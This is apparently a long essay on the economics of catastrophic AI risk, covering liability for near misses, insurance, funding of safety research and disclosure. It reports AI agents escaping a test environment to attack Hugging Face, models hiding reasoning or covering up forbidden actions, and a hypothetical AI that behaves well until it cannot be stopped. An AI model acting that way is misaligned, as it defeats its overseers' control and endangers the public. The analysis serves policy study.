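This sum makes the developer bear the full risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance of one was 10%, the developer expected to pay $200 million for a risk that cost society $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk. If the developer could instead expect ten near misses, $200 million for each would be enough. A court therefore needs to know how often near misses happen as well as how likely the catastrophe is.

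American law makes such awards difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. Due process concerns also make courts reluctant to award many times the actual harm, and Weil's $2 billion is 200 times that harm. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could extend punitive damages to uninsurable risks even without recklessness. The limit on large multiples may be harder to change, because it rests partly on the Constitution.

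The jury also has to estimate the probability of a harm that did not happen. An estimate of 0.02% would cut the award to $200 million, and an estimate of 2% would raise it to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly. That is true, but some policies need a less exact estimate. A punitive award changes with every change in the estimate, while a regulator who orders a three-month delay for testing, costing $2 billion, is right as long as the testing prevents more than that in expected harm.

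For the worst risks, the developer's assets again limit what it can pay. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would cost $80 billion. A developer with $100 billion could just about pay that, but no developer could pay the $80 trillion that a one-in-a-thousand chance would cost.

Weil accepts that the scheme works only if near misses are likely enough for developers to fear them and the precautions that prevent near misses also help prevent catastrophes. Weil sees no strong reason to doubt either condition, but both could fail. An AI system able to judge its own chances of success might behave well until nobody could stop it, leaving no near miss to punish.

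A developer might also reduce near misses without reducing the larger risk. Suppose again that the chance of a near miss is 10% and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2%. A filter that catches clumsy deception halves the chance of a near miss and saves the developer $100 million in expected punitive damages, but does nothing about the catastrophe. Better training halves the chance of a catastrophe, which is worth $1 billion to society, but leaves near misses as common as before. The training would also save the developer $100 million, but only if a jury recognised that the catastrophe had become less likely. A developer that didn't expect the jury to recognise this would choose the filter. Courts could correct this by charging more for near misses that share a cause with the catastrophe, if they could tell which ones do.

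The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this idea before Weil, in the blog post *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, changes its values, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson argues that such a specific chain of events should have many near misses for every full catastrophe, such as a system that tries to escape and fails. Owners would be strictly liable, would have to carry insurance, and would pay damages of

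D = (M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of eight danger signs contributed to the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property. If M were $10 million and F were 3, the owner would pay $20 million × 3⁴, or $1.62 billion, for an accident that did $10 million of harm and involved four of these signs. Hanson later added that most of the money should go to a much wider group than the victims.

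A jury using this formula counts danger signs instead of estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But whoever chooses M and F has to make much the same guess. Hanson wants a rule that costs little if the risk turns out to be small, and this one probably would cost little, since few accidents would then show many of the signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in the foom scenario, thought the rule might help if it applied worldwide.

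### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but Hugging Face found no other effect on its customers' models, data or applications. This looks like a near miss, because the damage was limited but more capable agents with a different aim could have done far more.

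California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without proper oversight and of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state wants court orders to stop these practices and end what it calls a public nuisance. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. These allegations are unproven. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson's reply that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

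None of the sums depends on how bad the attack could have been. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be about $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion, but that would depend on how many people OpenAI misled, not on how dangerous its agents were.

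Under Weil's rule, a jury that put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from this testing at one in 1,000 would want OpenAI to pay $1 billion. If the testing was expected to produce 80 near misses, that would be $12.5 million for each. Hanson's formula could give very different answers. If Hugging Face lost $5 million, and M stayed at $10 million and F at 3, OpenAI would owe $405 million if a court found three of the danger signs and $3.6 billion if it found five. The two extra signs might be negligent monitoring and intentional deception, and the parties would probably dispute both.

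The surrender of profits comes closer to changing a developer's decision than the other sums the state seeks. A developer that gains $1 billion by cutting corners is no better off if it always has to hand the money over, but it still comes out ahead on average if the state catches it only half the time. It would also be hard to work out how much profit came from testing experimental models.

California's main answer to the larger risk is to seek court orders. The attorney general warns that a future loss of control could threaten any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection. An order to test agents only in secure environments would reduce this risk without anyone having to price it. But a judge would have to decide which safeguards were good enough, much as a regulator would, and the order would bind only OpenAI.

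The case somewhat supports Weil's assumption that near misses will happen, at least with today's agents. But many may stay hidden. By the state's account, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents, and it learned of this attack from Hugging Face. Charging developers millions of dollars for each near miss would give them another reason to keep quiet.

It is less clear that preventing another incident like this one would prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI responded by isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. These measures should also make a worse escape harder, but they do not make a model more likely to follow instructions, and a more capable model might get around them.

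### Compulsory insurance

Insurance replaces a rare loss with regular premiums. If the insurer charges less when a developer is more careful, the developer has a reason to take care long before any accident. But a judgment-proof firm, one with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, has little reason to buy full cover. Shavell points out that when someone with $30,000 in assets insures against $100,000 of harm, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

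Several proposals would therefore make insurance compulsory. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. Under this proposal, a developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the model or raised enough capital to cover itself. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and wider punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes.

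Compulsory insurance works well only if insurers can see how careful a developer is. An insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but not how well the plant trains its operators. If insurers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, both pay the same premium, and a company may take less care than it would if it were uninsured and its own assets were at risk. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) argues that in that case it may be better to make firms hold a minimum amount of assets, though this can shut out firms that have little money. An AI developer's care is harder to check than a safety device, and more like operator training, because experts do not agree on how to test whether a model is safe.

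The limited amount of cover available is a bigger problem. In the December 2025 article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. Existing policies also almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

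Even $20 billion of cover would not change the decision of the developer with the three-month delay. A fair premium would be $600 million at a 3% risk and $400 million at 2%, so testing would save the developer $200 million in premiums. It also gains $1 billion by protecting itself, for a total of $1.2 billion, which is less than the $2 billion cost of waiting. The developer would wait only if it had to carry more than $100 billion of cover, five times what the market can supply.

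An insurer could refuse to cover the model until the developer had tested it. But the insurer would gain only $200 million from the testing, so a competitor could charge $200 million more for a policy without that condition, and the developer would take it. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that would cover only catastrophic risks. Developers could not avoid it by insuring themselves through subsidiaries. This insurer would not have to relax its standards to win customers, although it would still have no more than $20 billion at stake.

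Trout concludes in the article that insolvency is not the main problem for insurance to solve, though Trout and Weil had both argued earlier that it was. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion, though many start-ups could not. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout gives more weight to the race for market share, how easily rivals copy safety research, founders' overconfidence, and the damage one developer's accident could do to every developer's reputation.

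Trout's company figures are from 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion and Anthropic about $60 billion, and it was unclear whether either could pay $20 billion. Both are worth far more now. The trade publication Forkast put OpenAI's value at about $852 billion in 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. A $20 billion bill would be about 1% of Anthropic's value that day.

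These valuations strengthen Trout's conclusion for harm of up to $20 billion. But Trout chose that figure because it is the most that insurers could pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Another $16 trillion pandemic would cost nine times what Anthropic is worth. The leading developers can pay for insurable harm without insurance. When the harm is too large for them to pay, $20 billion of insurance hardly helps, so insolvency remains a serious problem for catastrophic risk.

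Market value also overstates what victims could collect. It depends largely on expected profits, and the share price would fall after a disaster, just when the developer needed to sell new shares to pay victims. But a more valuable developer has a much stronger reason to be careful, because it has more to lose. Cutting the chance of ruin by one percentage point is worth $17.5 billion to a developer worth $1.75 trillion, compared with $1 billion to one worth $100 billion. A delay would probably cost the more valuable developer more too.

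In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what nuclear companies could owe for an accident, made them insure up to the cap, and left the public to bear the rest. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested it as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so developers should bear as much of the risk as possible. The growth in developers' wealth strengthens this objection. A $20 billion cap would change little for a company that had only $20 billion, but it would excuse a company worth $1.75 trillion from most of what it could pay.

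### Payment from rivals, investors or the government

If a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, Friedman would make its rivals help cover the rest. Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one of them causes $1 trillion of harm. It pays $100 billion and the other four pay a total of $400 billion, so the victims recover half of their losses instead of a tenth.

The rivals would also have a reason to prevent the disaster. If three months of testing by one developer cut the risk by a percentage point, the testing would be worth $1 billion to each of the other four. Waiting costs the developer a net $1 billion, so the rivals could pay it to wait and still gain. A Coasean bargain might therefore work among five companies, though it would never work among eight billion people. Friedman also expects developers to agree on audits and share safety tools, and would exempt these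 agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

Each developer's share of the bill would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. But these figures measure a developer's size, and none falls when it tests for longer. To bargain over safety, rivals would also have to show each other closely guarded work. Even a careful developer could go bankrupt because of a reckless one.

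Sharing the bill could make a developer less careful, since others would pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible developer exhaust its own assets before its rivals pay. But he would consider exceptions, for example if a bankrupt developer's technology might end up with a less scrupulous owner, and the largest developers could then hope for a rescue. The scheme also applies only if a court finds the responsible developer liable, so it doesn't address harm that ordinary liability law fails to cover.

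*Catastrophe bonds* raise the money in advance. Investors put a sum in a protected account, typically for three to five years. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI developers could issue them too. Suppose safe investments pay 4% a year and investors care only about their average return. They would want about 7.2% interest on a bond with a 3% chance of a payout each year, and 6.1% if the chance were 2%. On a $10 billion bond, the safer developer would save about $110 million a year.

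In one version of the idea, each developer would decide which events trigger a payout. Supporters expect investors to demand more interest if the definition is vague or too narrow. This seems wrong for narrow definitions, because investors lose their money when a bond pays out. They would be happy with a definition so narrow that it almost never applied, which would leave victims with nothing. A regulator would probably have to write the definition. It would also have to make the bonds compulsory, because a judgment-proof developer has as little reason to issue one as to buy insurance.

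Neither insurers nor investors would charge for the risk of extinction. If everyone died, no insurer would have to pay a claim, and no investor would be worse off for having bought a risky bond instead of a safe one.

A government could charge for that risk. Trout proposes that it act as insurer of last resort and sell cover for disasters too large for private insurers. Cover for extinction would be worthless, so the premium would in effect be a tax of the kind Pigou proposed, and the government could spend the money on safety. The developer deciding whether to delay would pay a premium of $30 billion to cover $1 trillion of harm to others at a 3% risk, or $20 billion at 2%. Delaying to test would save it $10 billion in premiums, more than the $2 billion cost of waiting.

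But Weil's objection to a tax on AI risk, that nobody can yet measure the risk in advance, also applies to such a premium. If officials thought testing cut the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, they would lower the premium by $0.5 billion, and the developer would release the model early. Still, a catastrophe may happen without an earlier near miss to punish, and then a charge in advance is the only payment a government could collect, even if it relies on a poor estimate.

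## Safety research that anyone can copy, and public funding

Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would spend too little on safety research, because its rivals could use the results for free. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of such a good a society should buy. With an ordinary good, each buyer stops when one more unit is worth only its price. Many people can use the same unit of a public good, so society should keep buying until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to all of them together:

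MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the first person's gain from one more unit, MB₂ is the second person's, and so on. MC is the cost of that unit.

Suppose researchers are developing a method to detect when an AI system is deceiving its operators, and four AI developers could use it. Each stage of the research costs $100 million and improves the method by less than the stage before.

| Stage | Gain to each developer | Gain to all four | Gain to the public | Total gain |
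|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $120 million | $480 million | $600 million | $1,080 million |
| Second | $60 million | $240 million | $300 million | $540 million |
| Third | $30 million | $120 million | $150 million | $270 million |
| Fourth | $15 million | $60 million | $75 million | $135 million |
| Fifth | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million | $45 million |

A developer acting alone would pay for the first stage but not the second, and it would prefer that a rival pay for the first. If the four developers could share the cost and enforce their agreement, they would fund three stages, although society as a whole would be better off if the fourth were funded too.

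With full liability, the second stage would be worth $135 million to each developer if they shared the savings in damages equally. One developer would then fund two stages, which is only half of the research worth doing.

A government could pay for all four stages, but it would have to guess the figures in the table. Asking the developers would not help much, because a developer that expected to be billed according to its answer would understate its gain, and one that expected the government to pay would overstate it.

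### Which safety research pays for itself

Some safety research brings in so much business that it is worth funding even if rivals copy it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout gives the example of chatbots that invent facts. Banks hesitate to use an unreliable model for important work, so a developer that solved this would win many customers. Trout therefore expects competition to produce plenty of research on common failures. But protection against a rare disaster attracts few extra customers, so a start-up under pressure to raise revenue quickly has little reason to work on it.

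Trout also distinguishes between refining an established technique and looking for a new one. Developers have put a lot of work into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Exploratory research has high upfront costs, and rivals can easily copy the results because they are ideas rather than equipment. Trout's examples of young fields include tests for dangerous abilities; AI control, which looks for safe ways to use a system that nobody trusts; and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internals.

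Trout's evidence that developers neglect rare disasters is indirect. Journalists have reported that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 70% wanted safety research to get "more" or "much more" priority, up from 68% a year earlier. When the question included biased AI decisions as an example of a safety problem, the same share chose one of these two answers, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the most neglected.

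The survey is good evidence that researchers see a shortage, but it does not show the cause. They would give the same answers if developers neglected disasters because most of the harm falls on other people. For example, better locks on a data centre might stop thieves from stealing a dangerous model. Rivals would gain nothing to copy from those locks, but the developer may still spend too little on them because a theft would mostly harm others. Liability or a security rule might fix that, but a research grant would not.

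The origins of Trout's three young fields fit the public goods explanation fairly well. Two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, did the early work Trout cites on AI control and on testing for dangerous abilities. But OpenAI produced and published the early work on interpretability. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, finds that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Developers probably paid for much of the rest of that research. Some private funding is compatible with Samuelson's condition, which implies that private funders will pay for too little of this research.

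### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates more on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This looks like the shift that the public goods explanation predicts, from long-term science that would help everyone to work the company can soon use on its own models.

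Lindsey gives different reasons. People can check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team wants to find out why. Explaining a model completely has also proved difficult.

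None of these reasons involves rivals copying the work. A government laboratory that saw the same dangers might have made the same choice, and Anthropic's team still does some basic science. The case therefore only partly fits the diagnosis. A company is doing less of the research that markets are expected to neglect, but perhaps because other safety work has become more urgent.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes as a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. If the original goal is out of reach, both teams were right to move on, and public grants would only prolong a failing project. But Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a private company, and published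 the essay for anyone to read. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, which will eventually need something to sell to give their investors a return. If Cammarata is right, governments should be ready to support this sort of research when investors stop funding it.

### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

Paying for research produces a method, but the method prevents accidents only if developers use it. Economists distinguish these two steps by how the parties' contributions combine. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of the contributions to it, and Scott Barrett later applied the idea to global problems. If x₁ is the first party's contribution, x₂ the second's and so on, the amount of the good, G, can depend on them in three ways.

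| Type | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting carbon emissions |
| Best shot | G = the largest x | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest link | G = the smallest x | A sea wall to which each landowner adds a section |

Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot public good, because once one team has published a method that works, a worse one from another team adds little. A single government or rich donor can therefore pay for the discovery, whatever everyone else does. That funder should still back several approaches, since nobody knows which will succeed. If five independent projects each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

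Adoption is often closer to a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards. Suppose criminals want an AI model to help them make a dangerous virus. If three developers train their models to refuse and the fourth does not, the criminals will use the fourth. The fourth developer may already have free access to the training method but not use it because customers dislike a model that refuses too often.

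Accidents are a less extreme case. Suppose the method cuts each developer's chance of causing a disaster from 2% a year to 0.2%. The total risk from all four is about 8% a year if nobody uses the method and 0.8% if everybody does. If one refuses, it is about 2.6%. The three that use the method remove about two-thirds of the total risk, but most of what remains comes from the fourth.

Money can strengthen a weak link when the problem is a lack of funds. Rich countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poorer ones because the disease could return from anywhere. But a developer that earns an extra $1 billion by leaving out a safeguard would want at least $1 billion to include it, and paying one developer would encourage the others to hold out for payment too. Public funding can make a safety method available, but widespread adoption may require a rule that binds every developer at once.

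In their 2025 Oxford and Carnegie paper, Blomquist and colleagues use the same three categories. They class breakthroughs such as mathematical proofs of a system's safety as best shot, basic monitoring in every country as weakest link, and shared safety standards as a sum. They sensibly conclude that the remedy should match the type of problem, and that an international agreement wastes time where one organisation can do the job.

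Much of the paper is less precise. It treats AI safety as a single good that companies underfund because others share the benefits. This explains a shortage of safety methods, but not why a developer would refuse to use a method it already has. That refusal is more likely to come from competition or from indifference to other people's losses. Blomquist and colleagues do discuss competition between countries, which may fear that a rival will spend its money on offensive AI instead of safety.

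They also worry that calling AI safety a global public good could make it everyone's responsibility, and so reduce the pressure on the few developers and governments that create most of the risk. Companies might also invest less if they expected to have to share their findings. The first worry is easier to answer, because a government that pays for a method can also require developers to use it. Lower investment is a real drawback of compulsory sharing, but it matters little for exploratory research that companies would not have funded anyway.

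### How much a society should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to estimate the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

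Here η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, V is about 180. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is slightly less than 1.8% of income.

For the main estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that money could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The figure falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if money could remove at most a fifth of the risk.

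All of these inputs are guesses, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly when a small risk coincided with ineffective spending. These results ignore future generations. Giving future generations modest weight raises the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%.

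The estimates look too high even if all of Jones's assumptions are right. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the model, this cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The equations appear to include ten years of risk reduction but only one year of cost. With the full cost included, the first dollar buys about 42 cents of benefit for Americans alive today, so the best amount to spend in the main case would be zero. The modest weight on future generations triples the benefit to about $1.27, enough to justify some spending.

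This does not mean that present spending is high enough. Whether it is depends mostly on how much risk the next dollar removes, and Jones had no data on that. At $10 million a life, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it saves at least 100 lives on average. For a population of 340 million, that means cutting the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. In Jones's main case, the first $1 billion cuts it by only about one in eight million. Well-chosen research could plausibly do better, because the field is still small and its most promising projects should come first.

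A donor who could spend the money anywhere would set a higher standard. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), an online summary of Jones's paper by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist, drew the objection that some health charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To save as many on average, $1 billion of AI safety research would have to cut the chance of eight billion deaths by one in 40,000. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones's method follows ordinary government cost-benefit analysis, which concentrates on a country's own citizens. The reply is fair for a finance ministry but doesn't help a charity choose between AI safety and health in poor countries.

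### What funders spend now

The clearest recent figures are for philanthropy. The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
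| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is too high for AI safety alone, because Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks and some money is counted twice when funders give through one another. It also includes grants for policy work and training. Even $1.85 billion is about 0.006% of American GDP, so a government that wanted to spend 1% of GDP would have to spend about 160 times as much.

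Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Together they come close to being the single funder who can pay for a best-shot good, but research then depends on a few people's judgement. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that most of the big funders had long supported the field, and that growing attention to AI had not yet brought in many new donors.

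*A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began to fund the field. The sharp rise in donations since then may have reversed this. Some of the public programmes are small. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which has pooled just over £27 million from governments, charities and companies. Under this project, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2026) announced four one-year grants of $165,000 each, plus computing power.

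Developers may spend more than any of these sums on their own safety research, but they seldom publish the figures. Leading developers and philanthropists jointly set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its size at just over $10 million. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI alone spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about 500 times the size of the fund. One would expect such a small joint fund if each developer hoped the others would pay, though developers may also prefer to do safety research in-house.

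More money would not produce good research immediately. In September 2026 Coefficient invited people to found new AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A funder looking for founders on that scale is probably short of capable organisations as well as cash. Governments could help by training researchers and offering them stable jobs before rapidly expanding their grants.

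### Grants, prizes, tax credits and public laboratories

A tax credit lets a developer subtract part of its research costs from its tax bill. In the deception detector example, a 50% credit would cut the developer's cost for each stage to $50 million, and the developer would fund two stages. The credit would cost the government $100 million, half of it for a stage the developer would have funded anyway. To make the fourth stage worthwhile for the developer, the credit would have to exceed 85% and would cost the government more than $340 million. Grants for the last three stages would cost $300 million, as long as the developer still funded the first stage instead of holding out for a grant to cover it too.

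Tax credits also let the developer choose its projects, and it will prefer the ones that improve its products. It may also relabel ordinary product work as safety research, and tax officials would struggle to tell the difference. Credits are therefore a poor way to pay for research on rare disasters, though they could work for measures that officials can check, such as better security.

Grants suit exploration better, because researchers get the money before they know whether an idea works, and the funder can require them to publish. But the funder has to choose among ideas and may choose badly. Academics also need access to advanced models and a lot of computing power, which a small grant cannot buy.

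A funder that offers a prize does not have to choose an approach and pays only for success. But researchers bear the risk. If a project costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of winning, the prize has to be at least $500 million for the project to break even on average. The funder also has to define success. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI developers, and a judge can easily check whether an inspection has taken place. It is much harder to judge whether a method would catch deception by a future system more capable than any today.

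Some prizes reward work that researchers have already finished, so the funder does not have to describe the winning result in advance. By November 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund had awarded $75,000 in such prizes for work on AI systems that accept correction. These prizes are useful, but a new team cannot use them to pay its staff before it wins one.

A public laboratory employs researchers directly. It can pursue a question for years, study models that developers will not show to academics, and keep dangerous findings secret. But it has to compete with developers for staff, and a change of government can redirect its work. For exploratory research on catastrophic risk, the most promising approach seems to be combining grants to many independent teams with a public laboratory that has access to the best models. Jones suggests raising the money with a tax on the chips that developers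 use for AI. The government would not have to measure each model's risk to set such a tax, because the tax would be meant to fund research rather than to make developers more careful.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Public funding could also do harm, because research that helps people understand and supervise a model may also help them build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They also warn of safety-washing, in which developers present ordinary progress in capability as safety work.

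Suppose a new method makes each use of an AI system 20% less risky, but also makes the system more useful, so people use it 30% more. The total risk is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it was before. Even a method that didn't make the system more capable could reduce risk less than expected, since racing developers may respond to greater safety by moving faster.

Blomquist and colleagues reply that some safety work is easy to separate from capability, such as monitoring for harmful content, test procedures, plans for responding to accidents, and ways to shut a system down. Research on making models more reliable, or on supervising systems that are hard for people to check, is more likely to advance both safety and capability.

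If developers are eager to fund a project themselves, it probably improves their products, so it needs public money least. This is an imperfect guide, because controlling very capable systems may require research that also makes them more useful. For such cases, Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing results selectively or through trusted intermediaries. This would limit the spread of dangerous knowledge, but fewer researchers could find mistakes in the work and fewer developers could use it.

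## What developers know and others do not, and disclosure

In the example of the three-month delay, customers would have paid $1.5 billion more for a safer model if they could have checked that it was safer. The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market, such as the one for used cars, can lose its best products when buyers cannot check their quality. The same reasoning applies to AI.

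Suppose three developers each offer banks an AI agent that processes payments. The agents look alike, and a bank cannot tell how thoroughly each developer tested its agent. The figures are for a one-year contract.

| Testing | Worth to a bank | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | $10 million | $8 million |
| Moderate | $7 million | $6 million |
| Minimal | $4 million | $3 million |

A bank that can't tell the agents apart expects one worth $7 million, the average of the three, so it will not pay more than that. At $7 million the thorough developer loses $1 million on each contract and stops selling. Banks anticipate this, so they expect one of the two worse agents, worth $5.5 million on average. At that price the moderate developer loses $0.5 million and stops selling too. Only the minimally tested agent remains, and it sells for $4 million or less. If banks could tell the agents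 apart, one contract with each developer would create $4 million of value above cost, but now the market creates only $1 million.

The market does not always collapse. If nine developers in ten tested thoroughly and the tenth did the minimum, banks would pay up to $9.4 million, and the thorough developers would stay in the market. But each thorough developer would earn $1.4 million per contract, while the careless one would earn $6.4 million.

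### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Akerlof's car buyers face *hidden quality*, because each car is already good or bad before the sale and they cannot tell which. An AI developer's customers also face *hidden effort*, because the developer chooses how careful to be and can change its mind after signing the contract. If a bank paid a developer $10 million, trusting it to test thoroughly, the developer would earn $2 million by doing so and $7 million by testing minimally. A bank that understands this will not pay $10 million, even to a developer that intends to keep its word.

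A single inspection before a sale can reveal hidden quality, but hidden effort requires ongoing checks, because a developer can pass a test in March and stop monitoring its agents in April.

Sellers can solve part of the problem themselves. Tomei and colleagues note that some suppliers of AI services have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses, to keep up sales. Suppose a thoroughly tested agent has a 10% chance of a serious failure and a minimally tested one has a 60% chance, and each developer promises to pay the bank $15 million if its agent fails. The promise costs the thorough developer $1.5 million on average and the careless one $9 million. At a price of $11.5 million, the thorough developer would earn $2 million on average and the careless one would lose $0.5 million. The bank can therefore trust a developer that makes the promise. But the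 promise covers only the bank's losses, and no developer could keep it after a catastrophe.

Developers could also publish their test results. If they could prove the results cheaply, Akerlof's process would run in reverse. The thorough developer would publish, banks would assume the worst of anyone who didn't, and the moderate developer would then publish to avoid being taken for the careless one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and it suggests that markets may not need disclosure laws. But the argument fits AI badly, because experts disagree about which tests prove that a model is safe, and publishing the details can help rivals and criminals. It also holds only if buyers care about what they learn.

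### Who would act on better information

Customers and other groups cannot see how careful a developer is. The table shows what each group could do with better information and what it would lose if a developer caused $1 trillion of harm.

| Group | What it could do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy a safer model | The service, and a small share of the harm |
| Investors | Sell shares or replace directors | At most what they invested |
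| Insurers | Raise premiums or refuse cover | At most the policy limit |
| Regulators | Delay or forbid a release | Little money, but perhaps their jobs |
| The public | Vote, protest or sue | Almost everything |

Disclosure is limited as a remedy mainly because the groups with the most direct influence over a developer have fairly little to lose. Suppose a million businesses choose between two models, and everyone knows that one is riskier. If they all chose the riskier model, the chance of a $1 trillion disaster would rise by one percentage point, which is $10 billion of expected harm, or $10,000 from each business's choice. The riskier model is $2,000 cheaper. Even if these businesses shared the whole loss equally, each would bear only one cent of the expected harm from its own choice, and the others would bear the rest. Every business therefore buys the riskier model, even though it knows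 the danger.

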